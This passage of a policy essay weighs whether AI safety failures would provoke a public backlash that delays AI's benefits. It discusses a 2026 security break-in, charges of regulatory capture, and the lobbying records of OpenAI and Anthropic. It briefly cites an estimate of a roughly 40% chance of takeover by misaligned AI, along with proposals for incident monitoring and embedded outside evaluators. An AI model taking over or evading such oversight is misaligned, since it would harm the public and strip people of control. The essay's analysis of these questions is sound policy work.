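Officials were reacting to the discovery of a weakness, before anyone was known to have caused serious damage with it. Earlier that week, Trump had signed an order that invited companies to submit models for voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out using the order to create a licensing system. Fortune (2026) later reported that five Democratic senators had cited the export controls in a letter criticizing the administration's "unpredictable approach." The action looks hasty, and it shows that a government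 can interrupt harmless uses of AI along with dangerous ones even when there has been no accident.

This is the best evidence from 2026 linking weak safeguards to lost access to AI. A flaw in a safeguard led to the suspension, and fixing the flaw helped end it. But the suspension was short, and officials imposed it because of national security concerns rather than public anger.

### How people might react to a worse accident

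The break-in injured nobody, so it cannot show how the public and politicians would react if an AI system killed someone. According to Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen found the limited harm reassuring. The blog replied that the first sign of a danger is often mild, like the light rain at the edge of a hurricane.

Deaths may not be the deciding factor, however. Three Mile Island frightened the country without a confirmed death, and about 140,000 people left their homes. The Hugging Face attack disrupted a company's servers, but most people had no reason to feel in danger. An AI failure that cut off a city's electricity or emptied people's bank accounts might be a fairer test of the second premise, even if nobody died.

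A frightening event can also make ambitious rules seem possible without producing any. After the Second World War, governments seriously considered international control of nuclear technology, including an American proposal called the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed amid Cold War mistrust. The studies Hatz reviewed describe this as a brief period when proposals that would normally seem extreme were considered.

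On the third premise, the delays of 2026 lasted weeks, far less than the five-year break-even point in the invented example above. If a much worse accident led to a reaction like China's after Fukushima, the delay would still be well under five years, but a reaction like Japan's would cause a delay of more than five years.

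## What critics say, and the replies

Most critics of the lab leaders object to their safety warnings in general. Few have addressed the backlash argument itself, and only some of the general objections apply to it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when an established company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its competitors. After Amodei called for regulation on *60 Minutes*, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly argued that rules would benefit only Anthropic and other well-funded companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday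 at 0% and suggested that the leaders who warn of one have other motives, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

All three were attacking safety talk in general. The capture charge is that such talk hides a wish to hurt competitors, whereas people who make the backlash argument openly appeal to self-interest by warning companies that accidents would be bad for them.

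In a Semafor column, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." He saw a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks expected gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and worried that nobody fully understood the systems his company was building. Albergotti's evidence is weak, because he relied on his experience of judging corporate claims, and even sincere warnings can still serve the company that gives them. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincere but called the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

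The design of the rules is better evidence of whether they hold back startups than anyone's sincerity. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main requirements apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so they would do little to hold back a small startup. But *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that startups dispute that the exemptions spare them. In an August 2026 post on X, described in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had favored policies that slow the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to models improving as companies spend more on them, which would be true without any regulation.

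The four premises could be true even if Sacks were right about the motive. A company can exaggerate a real danger for profit, and how voters would react to an accident doesn't depend on why Amodei predicted it. Motive matters for claims that outsiders can't check. Anyone can study polls and the history of nuclear power, but much of the evidence about what models can do and what safeguards cost comes from the companies themselves, which is a good reason to want independent testing. Huang's motives should get the same scrutiny, because his company sells chips that AI developers might buy fewer of in a slowdown.

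A company might ask for modest rules early because it believed the backlash argument or because it wanted to burden its rivals, so the request is weak evidence of its motive. Accepting burdens that its rivals could avoid would be stronger evidence that it believed the argument.

### Warnings as a cause of backlash

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a datacenter. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, responded that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports his remarks alongside an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

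Huang made a similar complaint in July. According to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026), he thought the warnings had served their purpose and that predictions of mass unemployment were frightening Americans. Altman put more of the blame on how the industry had presented AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*, he thought the industry had explained the benefits badly, though he also thought some public skepticism of rapid change was probably healthy.

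This objection affects the backlash argument because, if warnings cause the hostility, leaders who keep predicting disasters in public are helping to produce the reaction that safety work is supposed to prevent. The order of events gives the objection some support. The NBC poll came before the Hugging Face break-in, and a researcher's later resignation seemed to stir the public more than the break-in had.

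But the poll can't show that safety warnings were responsible. Angelo also mentions electricity bills and the danger to children, and most of the warnings he cites are about jobs. Huang was complaining about job predictions too. A forecast that AI will replace office workers might make people hostile to AI without affecting how they would react to an accident.

Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column published after the attack on Altman's home, agreed that the companies' leaders had helped create public dislike of AI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But the column argued that such warnings were honest and looked increasingly accurate, so it made little sense for Altman to ask everyone to calm down now.

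Amodei gave a similar reply in June. He wrote that people worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real," and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should." In his August post he called the problem a crisis of trust that had been building for decades. He thought ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over," and would dismiss an advertisement saying AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. Until then, he argued, being honest about the risks doesn't reduce a company's credibility and may increase it. Ma noted that Amodei had nonetheless softened his predictions about jobs as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

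Neither side has good evidence about how candor affects public opinion. But if Amodei is right about how deep the distrust is, that strengthens the second premise, because people who already distrust a company are unlikely to give it the benefit of the doubt after an accident. They would presumably be even less forgiving if the company had played down the risk beforehand.

A company can do much of its safety work, such as testing its models and improving its monitoring, without publicly predicting a catastrophe. It is harder to push for safety laws without such warnings, because legislators need a reason to pass them.

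By September 2026, Lehane had called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that safety "is what allows progress to go further and benefit more people," and that a technical lead would matter little if people, institutions and governments did not trust AI enough to adopt it. Few OpenAI statements come closer to the backlash argument, although Lehane did not say that an accident would destroy that trust.

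### The safety advocates' objection

People who fear AI most can accept all four premises and still think the argument puts too much weight on delayed benefits, which they consider minor compared with the harm itself. In their view, a strong public reaction might be the correction that society needs. The argument also doesn't address a failure that nobody survives, which is the one they most want to prevent.

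Two responses to Amodei's January 2026 essay show part of this disagreement, although both were about how he discusses AI risk, not his argument that safety failures would set back AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had misunderstood the backlash against AI safety, which Amodei blamed on sensational language and extreme demands. Mowshowitz attributed it to a coordinated effort by political and economic interests, and to people's habit of concluding that a danger was overblown because it had not killed them yet. He granted that safety advocates had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

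If Mowshowitz is right, moderate language offers less protection from opponents than Amodei hopes. Mowshowitz also warned that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." He complained that Amodei writes of "autonomy" instead of AI taking over, which makes the warning easy to ignore for people who would rather not listen. He did agree that interventions should be as narrow as possible, as long as they are sufficient.

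Mowshowitz also endorsed criticisms by Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. He wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what is possible while political support is limited. That distinction matters here too, because a precaution can be necessary even if it is too unpopular to pass today.

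Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately described the scenarios as so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster," because it would get governments to regulate. The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the person. It also describes a best case and does not predict that such a disaster is the most likely route to regulation. Still, if Russell's account is accurate, someone running an AI company saw a possible benefit in the kind of event that the Center for a New American Security's commentary is meant to help prevent.

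The Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of what a much smaller warning shot can do. On September 4, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called it "a warning shot to us all" and asked the leading companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The break-in also fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then proposed requirements that would help close that gap.

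That is roughly what people hoping for a warning shot want. But OpenAI's requirements were only a proposal, and the pact would have been voluntary. In early October, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Congress had still not passed an AI law. A bigger accident might have moved Congress, but nobody can choose an accident's size in advance or be sure that frightened legislators will fix the right problem.

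The best reply to the safety advocates is that an argument from progress can persuade people who are unmoved by talk of extinction. Huang, for example, gives doomsday no chance at all, yet eight days after Hong's report he said at the White House that safety earns trust. A threat to AI's adoption might give him a reason to pay for a safeguard, which warnings about extinction do not. Safety advocates can add the backlash argument to their own, but replacing their own with it would be risky, because it justifies only safeguards that prevent more delay than they cause.

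### Lobbying, and companies that set their own pace

After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that society would have to change its laws through the democratic process. Platformer replied that OpenAI had fought legislators "at every turn," and gave these examples:

- OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 1047, which would have set safety standards for frontier companies. The governor vetoed it.
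- It had a subpoena delivered to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was directing or influencing such groups.
- It lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act.
- It backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, provided that it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI's own documents confirm that it wanted California to do less. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and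 had committed to federal testing, so it could have satisfied California largely by doing what it had already promised. Lehane also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from burdens that large companies could bear more easily. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports federal rules in place of separate state ones, as the Korean reporter 김 (2026) noted in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*.

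This objection is about the leaders' sincerity, and it applies to anything they say about safety. A company that thinks accidents could turn the public against AI should welcome rules that make accidents less likely, unless it thinks the rules are badly designed.

OpenAI has since changed its position. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) supported the California, New York and Illinois laws but warned against "policy creep." It appeared on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. In August the company asked California to go further than SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted mandatory monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.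 In September it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane said a recent jump in AI's capabilities had led the company to reconsider.

The change shows that OpenAI doesn't oppose every safety law, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the Illinois liability bill, because a duty to monitor models does not settle who pays when one causes harm. OpenAI's support also came late, after all four bills had passed the legislature, although Newsom could still have vetoed them. And supporting a law doesn't show that a company will obey it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a new coding model, but OpenAI denied the violation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

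The August request also revives the charge of regulatory capture. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could protect OpenAI from competition if they eventually covered more companies. OpenAI had already strengthened its own safeguards at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research," so it would gain if competitors had to bear similar costs. But Kimura accepted that increasingly powerful models might need such protections anyway.

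Dave Karpf is more critical of Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he granted that Amodei believes what he says but thought his commercial ambitions came first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they interfered with its plans.

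Karpf's most specific criticism is of the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. He rejected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, whom the government requires under threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the AI evaluators. He argued that if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if people invested in Anthropic match those salaries, the evaluators are hardly independent. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

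Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, and by November he had included evaluators in his outline for legislation. Anthropic had also begun working with some evaluators by then. That work and the delay of at least six weeks in training its next model partly answer the capture charge, because both burdened Anthropic without directly burdening its rivals. A company that only wanted to burden competitors would have little reason to take such steps itself first.

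These steps do not settle who decides, which is Karpf's main question. Anthropic chose the length of its own delay, and no law yet requires it to keep the evaluators or act on what they find. Its lobbying record is also mixed. Amodei admits he was ambivalent about SB 1047, and thezvi accuses Anthropic of using the case for narrow regulation against that bill even though the bill was narrow.

Yet the gap between what the leaders say and what they do is poor evidence against the backlash argument. If one company slows down alone, its rivals share the benefit without the delay. Leaders could therefore believe the argument completely and still do less safety work than it implies the industry should do. Voluntary promises do little to solve that problem, which supports Karpf's case for rules that companies can't revise for themselves.
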